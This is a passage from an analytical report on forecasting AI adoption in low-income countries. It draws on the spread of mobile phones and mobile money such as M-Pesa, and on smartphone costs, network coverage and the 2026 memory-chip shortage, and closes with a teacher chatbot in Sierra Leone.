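In 1999, Safaricom forecast that Kenya would have three million mobile subscribers by 2020, which amounted to a ceiling of about a tenth of the population. By 2009, Safaricom alone had more than four times that many.

Kenya's mobile operators still underestimated the ceiling after two years of sales far ahead of their plans. AP's *In Developing World, Informal Economy Drives Dizzying Wireless Demand*, a 2002 report from Nairobi, says that KenCell, Safaricom's competitor, had expected 49,000 subscribers by the end of 2001 and had more than seven times as many. Over 770,000 Kenyans had signed up with the two operators in less than two years, in a country with 320,000 landlines. Yet Safaricom's managing director, Michael Joseph, expected only a little more than two million users by 2007, and his counterpart at KenCell saw potential for three million, which was also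 Safaricom's original estimate. Aker and Mbiti report that subscriptions tripled between 2006 and 2009 to reach 17 million. That implies nearly six million in 2006, about double KenCell's estimate and a year before the date of Joseph's forecast.

Joseph thought people had underestimated the informal economy, the street traders and taxi drivers whose earnings official statistics miss. The operators had also raised the ceiling by selling airtime in small amounts and subsidising handsets down to $53. A ceiling calculated in 1999 from official incomes and that year's prices could not have reflected either the informal earnings or the operators' changes.

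*Forecasting the mobile communications market*, a paper from about 1996, reported that suppliers, operators and consultants elsewhere had also consistently underestimated the market over the previous decade. Tim Kelly, who wrote it, was head of operations analysis at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. He called forecasts only two years old "hopelessly out of date" and attributed much of the error to growth that had peaked twice. In almost every country the growth rate had risen and fallen as an S-curve predicts, then risen again from early 1993. The second rise had different causes in different countries. Germany switched from analogue to digital networks, Hong Kong's operators ran short of capacity and then got more, new companies entered the Philippine market and prices fell, and Swedish shops began selling handsets to ordinary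 households.

During the slowdown in Germany, only demand for analogue phones was nearing its limit. A logistic curve fitted then would have wrongly implied that mobile phones as a whole were approaching their ceiling.

Something similar may be happening with AI in South Korea, where adoption rose from 25.9% in early 2025 to 40.6% by the second quarter of 2026. With periods dated at their midpoints and a ceiling of 100%, the speed rose from 0.47 a year to 0.76, then fell to 0.59. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for AI-made pictures, and models that suddenly became much better at Korean. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. A curve fitted before GPT-4o would have missed the surge. Models may not yet have improved that much in the low-resource languages that many people in low-income countries speak, so a forecast for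 these speakers should allow for a second peak without assuming one.

Forecasts can also be too high. Kelly noted that Telepoint, a cordless phone that worked only near a public base station, did well in Hong Kong and Singapore but failed in Britain. He called satellite phones, including Iridium, an unknown. Iridium began service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. Forecasts of phone adoption all look too low partly because phones succeeded, and people seldom revisit forecasts for products that vanished. A forecaster who studied only phones would therefore learn to raise the ceiling for every technology.

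Curves without a ceiling overshoot too. African phone subscriptions grew about 48% a year up to 2008, when they reached 376 million. Three more years at that rate would have produced 1.2 billion subscriptions for just over a billion people.

Of the forecasts that overshoot, the one for mobile internet is the most relevant to AI. Aker and Mbiti reported in 2010 that under 4.2% of Africans had internet access. If access had grown from there at the rate of Kenyan handsets, 0.29 a year, it would have reached about 77% after fifteen years. The actual share in sub-Saharan Africa is 37%, which implies a rate of roughly 0.17 a year, though the comparison is inexact because the earlier figure includes North Africa. At 0.17 a year, AI adoption in the Global South would reach 50% in 2036.

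### What an average hides

The Global South figure combines very different countries, and the populous ones dominate it. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's estimate rose by 1.9 points for India and 0.1 for China. Misra and colleagues list China among the places where their usage records are incomplete, so part of the year's change in the Global South figure depends on weak data from one country.

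Estimates for single countries give later dates. All the speeds here cover the period from the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 and assume a ceiling of 100%.

| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Yearly gain in log-odds | Year adoption reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% | 0.22 | 2034 |
| Rwanda | 6.0% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 2037 |
| Ethiopia, Uganda and six neighbours (one shared estimate) | 6.4% | 7.6% | 0.21 | 2037 |
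| Zambia | 11.7% | 13.1% | 0.15 | 2038 |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | 0.14 | 2043 |

AI is spreading as fast in Rwanda as in the Global South, but from a lower starting point, which puts Rwanda more than three years behind. Zambia starts almost level with the Global South but falls behind because AI is spreading more slowly there. Kenya is the closest test of the phone comparison because both technologies spread there, and by this estimate AI is spreading at less than half the speed of handsets between 2006 and 2009. The estimate for AI may be too low, because Windows records capture little of the AI use on phones.

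The dates for the poorest countries also depend heavily on rounding, since a tenth of a percentage point is a larger fraction of 6% than of 15%. Rounding moves the date for the East African group by about a year either way.

A curve fitted to average adoption can give a fairly accurate date for a group of countries and still mislead about individual countries. Suppose two countries of equal size have 25% and 5% adoption, and both follow logistic curves with a growth rate of 0.28 a year and a ceiling of 100%. A curve fitted to their average, which starts at 15%, reaches 50% in a little under seven years, while the true figure is a little over seven. But when the average does reach 50%, 72% of people use AI in one country and 28% in the other. Anyone forecasting for low-income countries should fit a separate curve to each country that has its own estimate, and should treat a date for the Global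 South as a whole as probably too early for the rest.

### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in when technologies arrived.

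Comin and Mestieri also measured how intensively countries used technologies. Poor countries fell further behind on this measure even as their adoption lags shortened. Comin and Mestieri linked late adoption mainly to the divergence in incomes between countries in the nineteenth century, and lighter use to the divergence in the twentieth.

In a logistic curve, a longer adoption lag moves the midpoint m to a later date, and lighter use lowers the ceiling K. The match is loose because many of the measures are quantities, such as units of electricity, with no natural upper limit. It still shows that the risk in an AI forecast lies in estimating K. Figures from the first few years provide a good deal of information about the date of arrival and the early speed, where poor countries have been catching up, but very little about the ceiling, where they have historically fallen behind.

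A forecast of first use also leaves out how much each person uses AI. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the period, so a trader who asked one question in three months counts the same as an office worker who uses a chatbot all day. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people using AI was about four times as high in Singapore as in India, 58.6% against 14.2%. In August of that year, by the index that Appel and colleagues built, people in Singapore used Claude 17 times as much per working-age person. If Claude were typical of chatbots, the average user in Singapore would be doing about four times as much with AI as the average user in India. That factor of four is uncertain, because Indians may prefer other chatbots.

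A forecaster who cares about use should therefore fit one curve to the share of people who use AI and separately estimate how much each user uses it, for example in days per month. Suppose adoption eventually reaches 50% in a low-income country and 80% in a rich one, and users in the poorer country use AI a quarter as much. The poorer country would then have 63% of the richer one's adoption rate but 16% of its AI use per resident, which is close to the one fifth that comes from extending Comin and Mestieri's historical line to AI.

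## Correcting for cost, devices, power and networks

Forecasters who extend a curve fitted to past adoption assume that prices, signal coverage and electricity supply will keep changing as they have so far. The early forecasts for Kenyan phones failed largely because operators found new ways to sell to people with very little money. AI adoption could rise above or fall below its early curve. The biggest cost for a new user in a low-income country is now the smartphone, and smartphones became much more expensive in 2026. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how each cost affects how many people eventually adopt AI and how quickly they do so.

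### How phones became affordable

Mobile operators first sold phone service by contract and billed customers each month, so they wanted customers with a bank account, a fixed address and a steady income. Few Africans had all three. With prepaid airtime, a customer bought a card, typed its code into the phone and talked until the credit ran out. The operator had no unpaid bills to chase, and someone with no credit could still receive calls because the caller paid.

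Celtel began service in Uganda in 1995 and sold mainly to well-off customers. MTN, a South African operator, entered in 1998 with a prepaid offer, and within a year it had many times more subscribers than Celtel had gained in four years. Prepaid doesn't explain all of MTN's growth, because MTN was also Celtel's first competitor.

Selling airtime in small amounts also helped phones spread. A street trader may never have enough cash for a monthly fee but can buy a few minutes on a good day. Kenya's first phone owners were mostly young, educated, well-off men in towns. By 2009 more poor, elderly and rural people owned phones. Aker and Mbiti argue that this was partly because handsets were cheaper and airtime cards came in smaller denominations.

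A handset was a large purchase. The cheapest one in Niger cost as much as the millet a family of five would eat in five days. But a two-minute call could replace a trip of two to four hours to a market 65 kilometres away.

Lack of electricity did not stop phones either. Around 2009, barely a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity, yet 60% lived within range of a signal. Operators ran most of their towers on diesel, which let them build where the grid had not reached but meant hauling fuel to those towers. People without power at home paid to charge their phones at a shop or kiosk. Operators are still under pressure to use less diesel, according to GSMA Intelligence's *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026).

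These costs shaped where operators built. Buys, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), whose results Aker and Mbiti summarise, found that towers were more likely in places with more people and higher incomes, and in countries whose operators competed more. Towers were less likely on high or steep ground and far from main roads and big cities. These are correlations, but they fit the costs of building and refuelling towers. They also suggest that the people still without a signal live where coverage costs most, so a forecaster should expect coverage to grow more slowly as it nears 100%.

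### How one person's phone affects another's: Rwanda

Because of network effects, the cost of a handset affects more people than its buyer. Björkegren (2019), in *The Adoption of Network Goods*, measured this effect in Rwanda, using four and a half years of records from nearly all of the country's mobile subscribers. The records showed who called whom and for how long. Björkegren used them to estimate what a phone was worth to each person, and then what would have happened under different policies.

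1. **Value each contact.** Callers paid by the second, so people who kept talking must have valued the call at least as much as it cost. Björkegren compared calls made at different prices and levels of coverage to estimate how much each person valued being able to reach each contact.
2. **Value the phone.** A phone is worth the combined value of the contacts who already have one. Handset prices were falling, so people could also wait for a cheaper one. In simplified form, a person buys in month t once

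   v₁(t) + v₂(t) + … ≥ p(t) − δp(t+1)

Each v is the value of a month of calls with one contact who owns a phone, minus the cost of the calls. The handset costs p, and δ is slightly below 1 because people care a little less about next month's money. A policy change, such as a tax or a missing tower, changes when some people buy. That changes what a phone is worth to their contacts, so the model repeats the calculation until nobody's purchase date changes.

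Suppose a handset costs $30 this month and will cost $28 next month. Ignoring δ, buying now costs an extra $2. If calls with each contact are worth 50 cents a month, a person buys once four contacts have phones. A 50% tax raises the two prices to $45 and $42, so buying now costs an extra $3 and the person waits until six contacts have phones. In the meantime, the contacts have one person fewer to call, and some of them wait longer too. (These numbers are invented.)

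Rwanda, like many developing countries, taxed handsets heavily. Björkegren estimated that such taxes cost society up to 3.07 times the revenue they raised. Standard measures give a much lower figure because they leave out the effect on buyers' contacts. Taxing calls instead of handsets would have raised the net benefit to poorer users by at least 26%. The government also required the operator to serve rural areas, which lowered its profits but raised total welfare. An operator considers only its own revenue when deciding whether to build a rural tower, but much of the benefit goes to callers on both ends of the line.

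The data cover only people who bought a phone during those years, so they are weaker evidence about how a lower price would have affected people who never bought one. Rwanda also subsidized handsets in selected rural areas, equal in number to about 8% of all the phones in the country. Some of the subsidized phones ended up in cities, but people used them as much as others used phones bought at retail prices.

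The Rwandan multiplier applies to smartphones, which people buy largely to reach others on WhatsApp. A tax that delays one person's smartphone purchase also delays purchases by some of their contacts, and so delays access to AI for all of them. A forecaster should not apply the multiplier directly to chatbots, because their value hardly depends on how many friends use them.

### Most people offline now have a signal

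The coverage gap is the share of people who live outside the range of a mobile internet signal, and the usage gap is the share who live within range but do not use mobile internet. The main source for both is the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. The African figures for 2015 and 2024 come from TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, and those for 2025 from EconoTimes' *Africa’s Mobile Internet Use Trails Coverage by 64%, GSMA Says* (2026). The world row is based on totals the GSMA published in September 2026.

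| | Coverage gap | Usage gap | People using mobile internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, 2015 | 41% | about 45% | about 14% |
| Africa, 2024 | 9% | 64% | 27% |
| Africa, end of 2025 | 8% | 64% | 28% |
| World, end of 2025 | about 4% | about 38% | 59% |

Between 2015 and 2024, mobile internet coverage reached another 32% of Africans, but the share using it rose by only about 13 points. Almost nine in ten of the Africans who do not use it are now within range. If operators covered everyone and the newly covered took it up at the same rate as those already covered, use would rise by two to three points. The gain would probably be smaller, since the remaining areas are poorer.

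Use can catch up after coverage has spread. Kenya's voice network hardly expanded between 2006 and 2009, yet handset ownership rose by about three quarters. Mobile internet may follow the same path, but its growth has slowed. About 160 million people worldwide came online in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024.

The GSMA counts people who use mobile internet on their own device. The ITU counts people who use the internet by any means, including a borrowed phone or an office computer, which helps explain why its figures for Africa are higher than the GSMA's. The ITU estimated that 23% of people in low-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries, as the trade news site Developing Telecoms reported. Its figure for low-income countries a year earlier was 27%. The fall probably reflects revised estimates, and perhaps changes in the list of countries, rather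 than people going offline. Whatever the cause, 23% is the better current upper limit on the share of people who can use chatbots that need the internet.

### The price of going online

Going online takes a device and data. The ITU found that mobile data was unaffordable in about 60% of low- and middle-income countries in 2025, although the median price had fallen. The United Nations target is an entry-level data plan for less than 2% of average monthly income. TelecomLead, citing GSMA figures, reports that data in sub-Saharan Africa cost about 2% of monthly output per person, while the median entry-level smartphone cost $39, or 26%.

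The handset is therefore a larger obstacle to using text chatbots than the price of data. The Sierra Leone study showed that a chatbot answer uses far less data than a web page, so someone who can afford a few web pages a month can afford a great many answers. Data prices matter more for voice conversations, pictures and video, and may help explain the ITU's finding that a typical user in a high-income country generates nearly eight times as much mobile data as one in a low-income country.

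Average income understates how expensive a phone is for people who are still offline, because they earn less than the average. The GSMA estimated that at the end of 2025 an entry-level internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and the poorest fifth in sub-Saharan Africa 76%. In Zambia, a $39 phone costs about 35% of average monthly output per person, and the share is much higher for a poor farmer.

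Phones spread quickly in Kenya when the cheapest handset cost half an average month's income. Today's smartphones are cheaper than that by the same measure, so price can't fully explain why they are spreading slowly. A first mobile phone saved people long journeys and let them make calls where landlines had never arrived. Many people now already own a basic phone that makes calls and must decide whether a smartphone is worth the extra money. In the GSMA's surveys, handset cost was the most common barrier and a lack of digital skills came second, so a forecaster who corrects only for price would set the ceiling on adoption too high.

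The GSMA also estimated that, until about a year ago, almost 1.6 billion of the 3.1 billion people in the usage gap could have afforded a $30 smartphone, and about 2.2 billion could have afforded a $20 one. That leaves about 900 million who could not have afforded even the $20 phone. These estimates are upper limits for a forecast, since not everyone who can afford a phone will buy one.

Governments could lower phone prices by cutting taxes. Removing all taxes and duties on phones under $100 could reduce prices in Africa by up to 50%, according to the GSMA, whose members would gain customers. In April 2025, South Africa removed a 9% duty on smartphones priced below 2,500 rand. Official figures reported by EconoTimes show that sales of entry-level smartphones fell by 7.9% a month for the nine months before the change, then rose by 3.7% a month until December. At those rates, sales more than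 halved and then recovered to about two thirds of their earlier level. Some buyers may have put off a purchase until the duty ended, so the rise probably overstates the lasting effect.

### The 2026 rise in phone prices

Phones and AI data centres need the same kinds of memory chips. As data centres bought more of them, memory prices more than doubled in the six months to early 2026, then rose a further 80 to 90% in the second quarter, according to the GSMA. Memory therefore became at least 3.6 times as expensive in nine months. The increase affects cheap phones most, because manufacturers earn too little on each one to absorb the extra cost.

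In December 2026 the market research company IDC forecast that manufacturers would ship about 180 million smartphones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026). Phones under $200 would fall from 42% of the world market to 19%. IDC expects total shipments to the Middle East and Africa to fall by 20.1% in 2027, compared with 4.5% in Western Europe.

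IDC also expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027, or about 50% over the two years. This overstates the rise for any particular phone, because the average also goes up when cheap models disappear from the shops. But losing those models hurts poor buyers, who may find no phone they can afford.

The size and length of the shortage are uncertain. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a larger fall for the year than the 14% in IDC's December version, but IDC then cut its forecast for 2027. Counterpoint, another research company, expects shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half of IDC's 12.6%. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more...* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028. The research company TrendForce thinks prices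 of the older memory used in budget phones could start falling in 2027.

A fall in sales can cause a much larger percentage fall in the number of new smartphone owners. Suppose 30 of every 100 people in a country own a smartphone, owners replace their phones every four years, and three more people buy their first one each year. Yearly sales are then 10.5 phones per 100 people, made up of 7.5 replacements and 3 first phones. If sales fall by 20% to 8.4 and owners replace their phones as before, only 0.9 people buy a first phone, a drop of 70%. If owners keep their phones for five years, replacements fall to 6 and 2.4 people can buy a first phone. How long people keep their phones and how many they resell therefore matter as much as sales.

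The memory shortage has also disrupted plans for cheaper phones. In March 2026 the GSMA planned to test 4G smartphones at about $40 in six African countries, but TechAfrica News (2026) identified memory prices as the obstacle. By September, the GSMA considered $20 and $30 phones unfeasible.

### Ways round the smartphone

**Text messages.** In 2023, 63% of Africans owned a mobile phone and 37% used the internet. A chatbot that works by ordinary text message (SMS) could therefore reach many people who are offline, but the price of messages is the obstacle. The Center for Global Development's *AI at the EU–AU Summit* cites Björkegren's estimate that one SMS can cost as much as 58,775 messages of similar size sent as mobile data. Running the AI model for 100 exchanges costs about $0.09, while sending them by SMS costs $5.32. Together, these costs equal almost 5% of Zambia's average monthly output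 per person.

Björkegren estimates that most of that price is profit margin. The median markup worldwide may reach 9,000%, which would make the price of an SMS 91 times what it costs the operator to send. Without the markup, the 100 exchanges would cost about $0.15 in total. Operators have little reason to give up that income unless regulators press them or a government pays. At current prices, a ministry that gave a million people 100 exchanges each would pay about $5.3 million for messages and $90,000 for the model. West African regulators have already acted together to cut roaming charges across nine countries, so a joint limit on SMS prices is conceivable.

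An AI assistant that works over voice calls also reaches people who cannot read, about a third of African adults. In Rwanda, MTN and Viamo are testing Miss Baza, an assistant meant to work in English, French and Kinyarwanda. Callers normally pay by the minute, so slow answers and misheard questions cost them money. Misheard questions are far more common in languages such as Swahili than in English.

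A small open-weight model can run on a phone without a signal or data charges once someone has copied it there, but the phone's memory limits the model's size. Shrunk to half a byte per parameter, as is common, a model with two billion parameters takes up about one gigabyte and one with eight billion about four, and the phone needs more memory for everything else. The smaller version of Gemma 3n, which Google released in 2025 for phones, needs about two gigabytes. Many cheap phones have only two to four gigabytes in total, and the memory shortage makes larger amounts less affordable. Running a model also drains the battery, which matters to people who pay for each charge. Small models also make more mistakes than large ones. Offline models look more practical on one shared computer in a school or clinic than on millions of cheap phones.

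People can already use free chatbots without a subscription, and mobile operators can lower the cost further by selling cheap data for a single app or adding AI to an airtime package. In July 2025 the Indian operator Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search service. Such offers help people who already have a smartphone, so they can speed up adoption but do little to raise the share of people who eventually adopt AI. The supplier can also end them at any time.

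Microsoft's estimates miss most people who use AI by text message, by phone call or offline. A forecast of Microsoft's figures should therefore leave these users out, while a forecast of all AI use should count them separately.

### A checklist for correcting the curve

| Constraint | What to find out | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Share of people outside mobile internet coverage | Cap the ceiling at the share covered; let it rise slowly, since the last areas cost most |
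| Smartphone price | Price of the cheapest internet phone against the income of the poorest, not the average | Set the ceiling near the share who own one or could afford one |
| Handset taxes | Duties on phones under $100, and planned changes | After a cut, let the ceiling rise faster; expect a short jump in sales |
| Memory shortage | Latest forecasts for cheap phones; how long people keep theirs | Hold the ceiling level until about 2028 and widen the range after that |
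| Data price | Cost of a basic data plan as a share of monthly income | Lower the speed for voice and video; change little for text |
| Electricity | Access at home, and paid charging nearby | Lower use per person more than the ceiling |
| Text and voice services | Price of messages and minutes; who pays | Raise the ceiling towards phone access only if the service is cheap for users |
| Offline models | Memory in phones people can afford | Leave the national ceiling alone; add schools and clinics separately |
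| Free offers and bundles | Which operators offer them, and until when | Raise the speed while they last |

Because these constraints overlap, a forecaster should start from the lowest ceiling that any one of them sets on adoption, rather than subtract each in turn. People outside coverage, for example, are usually poor as well, and most would not own a smartphone even if an operator built a tower nearby. In most low-income countries the lowest ceiling will be the share of people already online, which should rise over the forecast period as more people buy phones.

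The memory shortage makes surprisingly little difference to the forecast for Zambia. About 34% of Zambians are online. If that share grows by 1.4 points a year, roughly Africa's pace since 2015, it will reach 47% by 2035, or 44% if growth pauses for two years. With either figure as the ceiling on AI use, a curve through Microsoft's two estimates for Zambia puts AI use at about 31% of working-age people in mid-2035. AI use is now about 13%, so it has room to grow among people who are already online. If phones stayed too expensive for newcomers and the ceiling stayed at 34%, the forecast would be 27%.

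## Judging whether people will find it useful: lessons from mobile money

A person with a smartphone, a signal and money for data may still see no reason to use a chatbot. Mobile money is a better guide to whether people will find AI useful than voice calls, which are useful to almost everyone because almost everyone has somebody to call. Mobile money services let people store and send money through a phone account, and local agents convert it to and from cash. M-Pesa, the best-known service, reached half of Kenyan adults in about three years. In South Africa, a phone company launched it twice and then closed it. Forecasters can compare such cases to list the conditions to check before assuming that people who could use an AI service will do so.

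### How M-Pesa works

Safaricom launched M-Pesa (*pesa* is Swahili for money) in March 2007. A transfer has four steps.

1. The customer shows an identity document at a shop that acts as an M-Pesa agent and opens an account. The account goes with the phone number and works through a text menu on the SIM card, so even the cheapest handset will do.
2. To pay in, the customer hands over cash, and the agent sends the same amount of electronic money from the shop's M-Pesa account to the customer's.
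3. To send money, the customer opens the menu and enters the recipient's number, the amount and a secret code. Both people get a text message confirming the transfer.
4. The recipient visits any agent, sends the electronic money to the shop's account and takes cash in return.

Heyer and Mas (2012) point out in *Seeking Fertile Grounds for Mobile Money* that cash and electronic money change hands at the same moment, so neither side risks the other not paying.

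Agents call their stock of cash and electronic money the float, and managing it is the hard part of the job. Suppose an agent starts the day with 10,000 shillings of each. If customers deposit 6,000, the agent has 16,000 in cash but only 4,000 in electronic money, and must turn away the next person who wants to deposit 5,000. Agents in towns, where people deposit money to send home, tend to run out of electronic money, while agents in villages tend to run out of cash. Both have to keep swapping one for the other, and most do so almost daily, according to research reviewed in *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023).

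### Why Kenya took it up

M-Pesa began in October 2005 as a pilot funded by a British government grant and tested with clients of a microfinance lender. After hearing from those clients, the team rebuilt it as a way to send money to family and friends. Many Kenyans who had moved to towns for work needed to send money to relatives in villages every month, but had few safe ways to do it. According to a survey cited in *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015), 90% of money transfers within Kenya went by phone by about 2012.

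Safaricom's size also helped. A transfer service is of little use until the people you want to pay can use it, and Safaricom had about two thirds of Kenya's mobile subscribers. The central bank let the company start without a banking licence and issued its electronic money regulations only in 2013. Safaricom also built its agent network early. In early 2008 the country had fewer than 1,000 bank branches and about 3,000 M-Pesa agents. The average household lived 4.9 km from an agent in 2007 and 1.4 km from one in 2015, when the nearest bank branch was still 6 km away.

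The table tracks the spread of M-Pesa, and later of mobile money in general, in Kenya. The figures up to 2011 come from Brookings (2016), those for 2014 and 2021 from Suri and colleagues, and the most recent from the World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025).

| Date | Reach in Kenya |
|---|---|
| End of first month, 2007 | 20,000 customers |
| End of first year | 2 million customers |
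| Within three years | Almost 10 million customers, half of all adults |
| 2011 | 72% of people living on less than $1.25 a day |
| 2014 | 97% of households had an account |
| 2021 | 67% of adults had an account |
| 2024 | 87.5% of adults had an account |

(A household counts if one member has an account, so the 2014 figure can be higher than the one for 2021.)

If M-Pesa's 10 million customers were half of Kenya's adults, the 2 million it had two years earlier were a tenth. Going from 10% to 50% in two years raises the log-odds of use by about 1.1 a year, nearly four times as fast as Kenyans bought handsets between 2006 and 2009. M-Pesa could spread that fast because its customers already had phones. AI chatbots have the same advantage among smartphone owners, yet the log-odds of AI use in the Global South are rising by only about 0.22 a year.

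### South Africa and Nigeria

Vodacom, South Africa's largest mobile operator, launched M-Pesa there in 2010 with a bank as its partner, relaunched it in 2014 and shut it down in 2016. South Africa was about five times as rich as Kenya per person, and more than half its adults already had a bank account, so fewer people needed a new way to send money. Only banks could issue electronic money. Vodacom had 42% of mobile subscribers, so sender and recipient were less likely to both be its customers. Across all its mobile money services, South Africa had about one agent per 10,000 adults, compared with 48 in Kenya. Eight years after the first of these services opened, 0.3% of South African phone users were active on one.

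Nigeria looked more promising, because only 30% of adults had an account with a bank or similar institution in 2011. But the central bank let telephone companies offer mobile money only as partners in a service led by a bank, although other non-banks could issue it themselves. The companies with the customers, the brand and the airtime sellers therefore could not run their own service. Banks and start-ups launched 19 services, and after two years 0.3% of phone users were active on them. Around 2015, Nigeria had 3,567 mobile money agents, fewer than its 4,989 bank branches. Uganda, with about a fifth of the population, had 41,794 agents. In 2021, 9% of Nigerian adults had a mobile money account.

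The central bank eventually loosened the rules, and the operators MTN and Airtel opened their own services in 2022. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, the GSMA's yearly survey (Storchi, 2026), reports that the number of registered agents of all kinds rose from 83,500 in 2018 to 1.3 million in 2022. In 2015, a forecaster could have predicted slow growth from the old rules, but predicting when the central bank would change them was much harder.

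### Twenty-two countries compared

Evans and Pirchio compared 22 developing countries, chosen to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. They judged that mobile money had taken off strongly in eight, grown weakly in three and failed in eight, and did not classify the other three. The first two rows of the table count countries by their assessment of how much the rules restricted companies other than banks.

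| | Took off strongly | Grew weakly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with minimal restrictions | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Countries with moderately heavy or heavy restrictions | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Median agents per 10,000 adults | 27.6 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Median yearly output per person | $1,007 | $1,871 | $2,296 |

Their main conclusion is that heavy regulation usually makes mobile money fail, especially a requirement that banks take the lead. The contrast between heavily and lightly regulated countries is striking, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of regulation from that of poverty. The poorest countries had the most need for mobile money and also tended to regulate it lightly, perhaps because they had so few banks to protect. It is also unclear whether agents cause success, because shops sign up as agents when there are customers to serve, and customers sign up when there are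 agents nearby.

Identity checks seem to have mattered less than who could run the service. Kenya required full checks for every account. Nigeria and South Africa both offered small accounts with lighter checks, but mobile money still failed there.

In the first row of the table, seven of the nine countries with light rules succeeded, but that 78% overstates the chance of success for such countries in general. Evans and Pirchio picked successes on purpose, and in most countries mobile money had not taken off. Seven of their eight successes had light rules, as did two of the other eleven countries. If the true success rate was one in five, the chance that a country has light rules and succeeds is 0.2 × 7/8, or 0.175, and the chance that it has light rules and does not succeed is 0.8 × 2/11, or 0.145. A country with light rules would therefore have a 55% chance of take-off, and one with heavier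 rules about 4%. The same correction applies to any collection of AI success stories.

Evans and Pirchio also concluded that mobile money takes off quickly or not at all. The strong successes took a median of 17 months to take off, while the failures had been running for a median of 63 months. But Burkina Faso, which they counted as a failure six years after its first launch, was in the top category of the GSMA's index of mobile money use by 2025. In 2015, it would have been safer to forecast that mobile money would not take off there within five years than that it never would.

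Companies ran 347 mobile money services in 102 countries in 2025, and customers moved more than $2.1 trillion through them. People used 593 million of the 2.3 billion registered accounts, or 25.7%, in a typical month. East Africa had 193 million of these active accounts, and Southern Africa had 5 million.

### From mobile money to AI

When a service may either take off or fail, it is better to forecast the two outcomes separately and estimate how likely each one is than to draw a single growth curve. Suppose a ministry plans an advice line for farmers and sees a 30% chance that it reaches 60% of them and a 70% chance that it stalls at 3%. The average is about 20%, which is far from either outcome.

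Judging whether people will find a service useful matters more for forecasting a single AI service than for forecasting national AI use. M-Pesa needed senders, recipients and agents all at once, so it could collapse if any group held back. Chatbots don't need several groups to join at once, and a national figure counts people who use any of a dozen of them, so the total hardly changes if one fails. A service for teachers, nurses or farmers depends much more on local conditions, and four of those stand out in the history of mobile money.

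| Condition | M-Pesa in Kenya | Chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone | What to find out for another AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frequent unmet need | Sending money home | Facts and lesson plans, in schools with few resources | How often the need comes up, and what people do about it now |
| A trusted channel | A text menu from the biggest operator | WhatsApp | Whether the intended users already open it every week |
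| A local intermediary | Agents earning commission | A school network and non-profit staff who ran training | Who helps new users, and who pays for that help |
| Permission to operate | The central bank let an operator start | Access to government schools | Licences, taxes, data rules and the terms of phone companies |

Whether people need a service comes first, because a low price won't make them use one they don't need. In the Gambia, researchers offered discounts on withdrawals to people who had a mobile money account but had never used it. The offer made them more aware of the service but did not increase their use of it.

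The kind of phone a service needs limits how far down the income scale it can spread. In 2024, 92.7% of Kenyan adults had their own mobile phone and 54.9% had a smartphone. Mobile money works on both basic phones and smartphones, and 87.5% of adults had an account. In sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, more adults had a mobile money account (40%) than a smartphone (32.9%). A chatbot that needs a smartphone could reach far fewer people than M-Pesa can, even if people found it just as useful.

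AI services are weakest on the third condition. M-Pesa agents earned a commission on each transaction, so the network could grow without a donor. The people who show others how to use an AI service usually work for a charity or a pilot project, so their number grows only as fast as its budget. Intermediaries can also drive customers away by overcharging. A study in Ghana found that mobile money agents overcharged in 27% of transactions.

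AI needs less permission than mobile money did, since a chatbot doesn't need a central bank's approval. But a service that gives medical advice, runs over a phone company's text messages or sends users' questions to servers abroad may still need someone's approval. In the GSMA's 2025 survey of mobile money providers, almost a quarter said that rules on sending data across borders had become less favourable, the worst result for any area of regulation. Governments can also tax a service after allowing it. Ghana introduced a 1.5% tax on electronic transfers in 2022, and people responded by using mobile money less or splitting their payments. The government abolished the tax in 2025. Zambia now charges a levy on each transfer between individuals.

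### AI services that caught on and ones that stalled

The chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone is the best-documented case of an AI service that poor users took up. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), an account of the first pilot, explains that the designers chose WhatsApp because it works on weak connections and teachers already knew it. A month's subscription to the paid version of ChatGPT would have cost 52% of the country's monthly output per person. The designers limited the chatbot to questions about education, had it answer in short, simple English, and instructed it to assume a classroom with few resources.

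Over 17 months the teachers sent 40,350 questions. About 69% asked for facts or explanations of concepts, and 11% were about lesson plans and tests. Web search could in principle have answered most of these questions. But when Björkegren and colleagues asked a smaller group of the teachers where they looked for information about teaching, 77% named the chatbot, 69% books and 37% the internet.

Web search worked badly for the teachers. Only about 2% of the results for their questions came from Sierra Leonean websites, and 86% came from American ones. In a blind comparison, 25 teachers from around the world judged that 10% of the chatbot's answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the web pages. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones.

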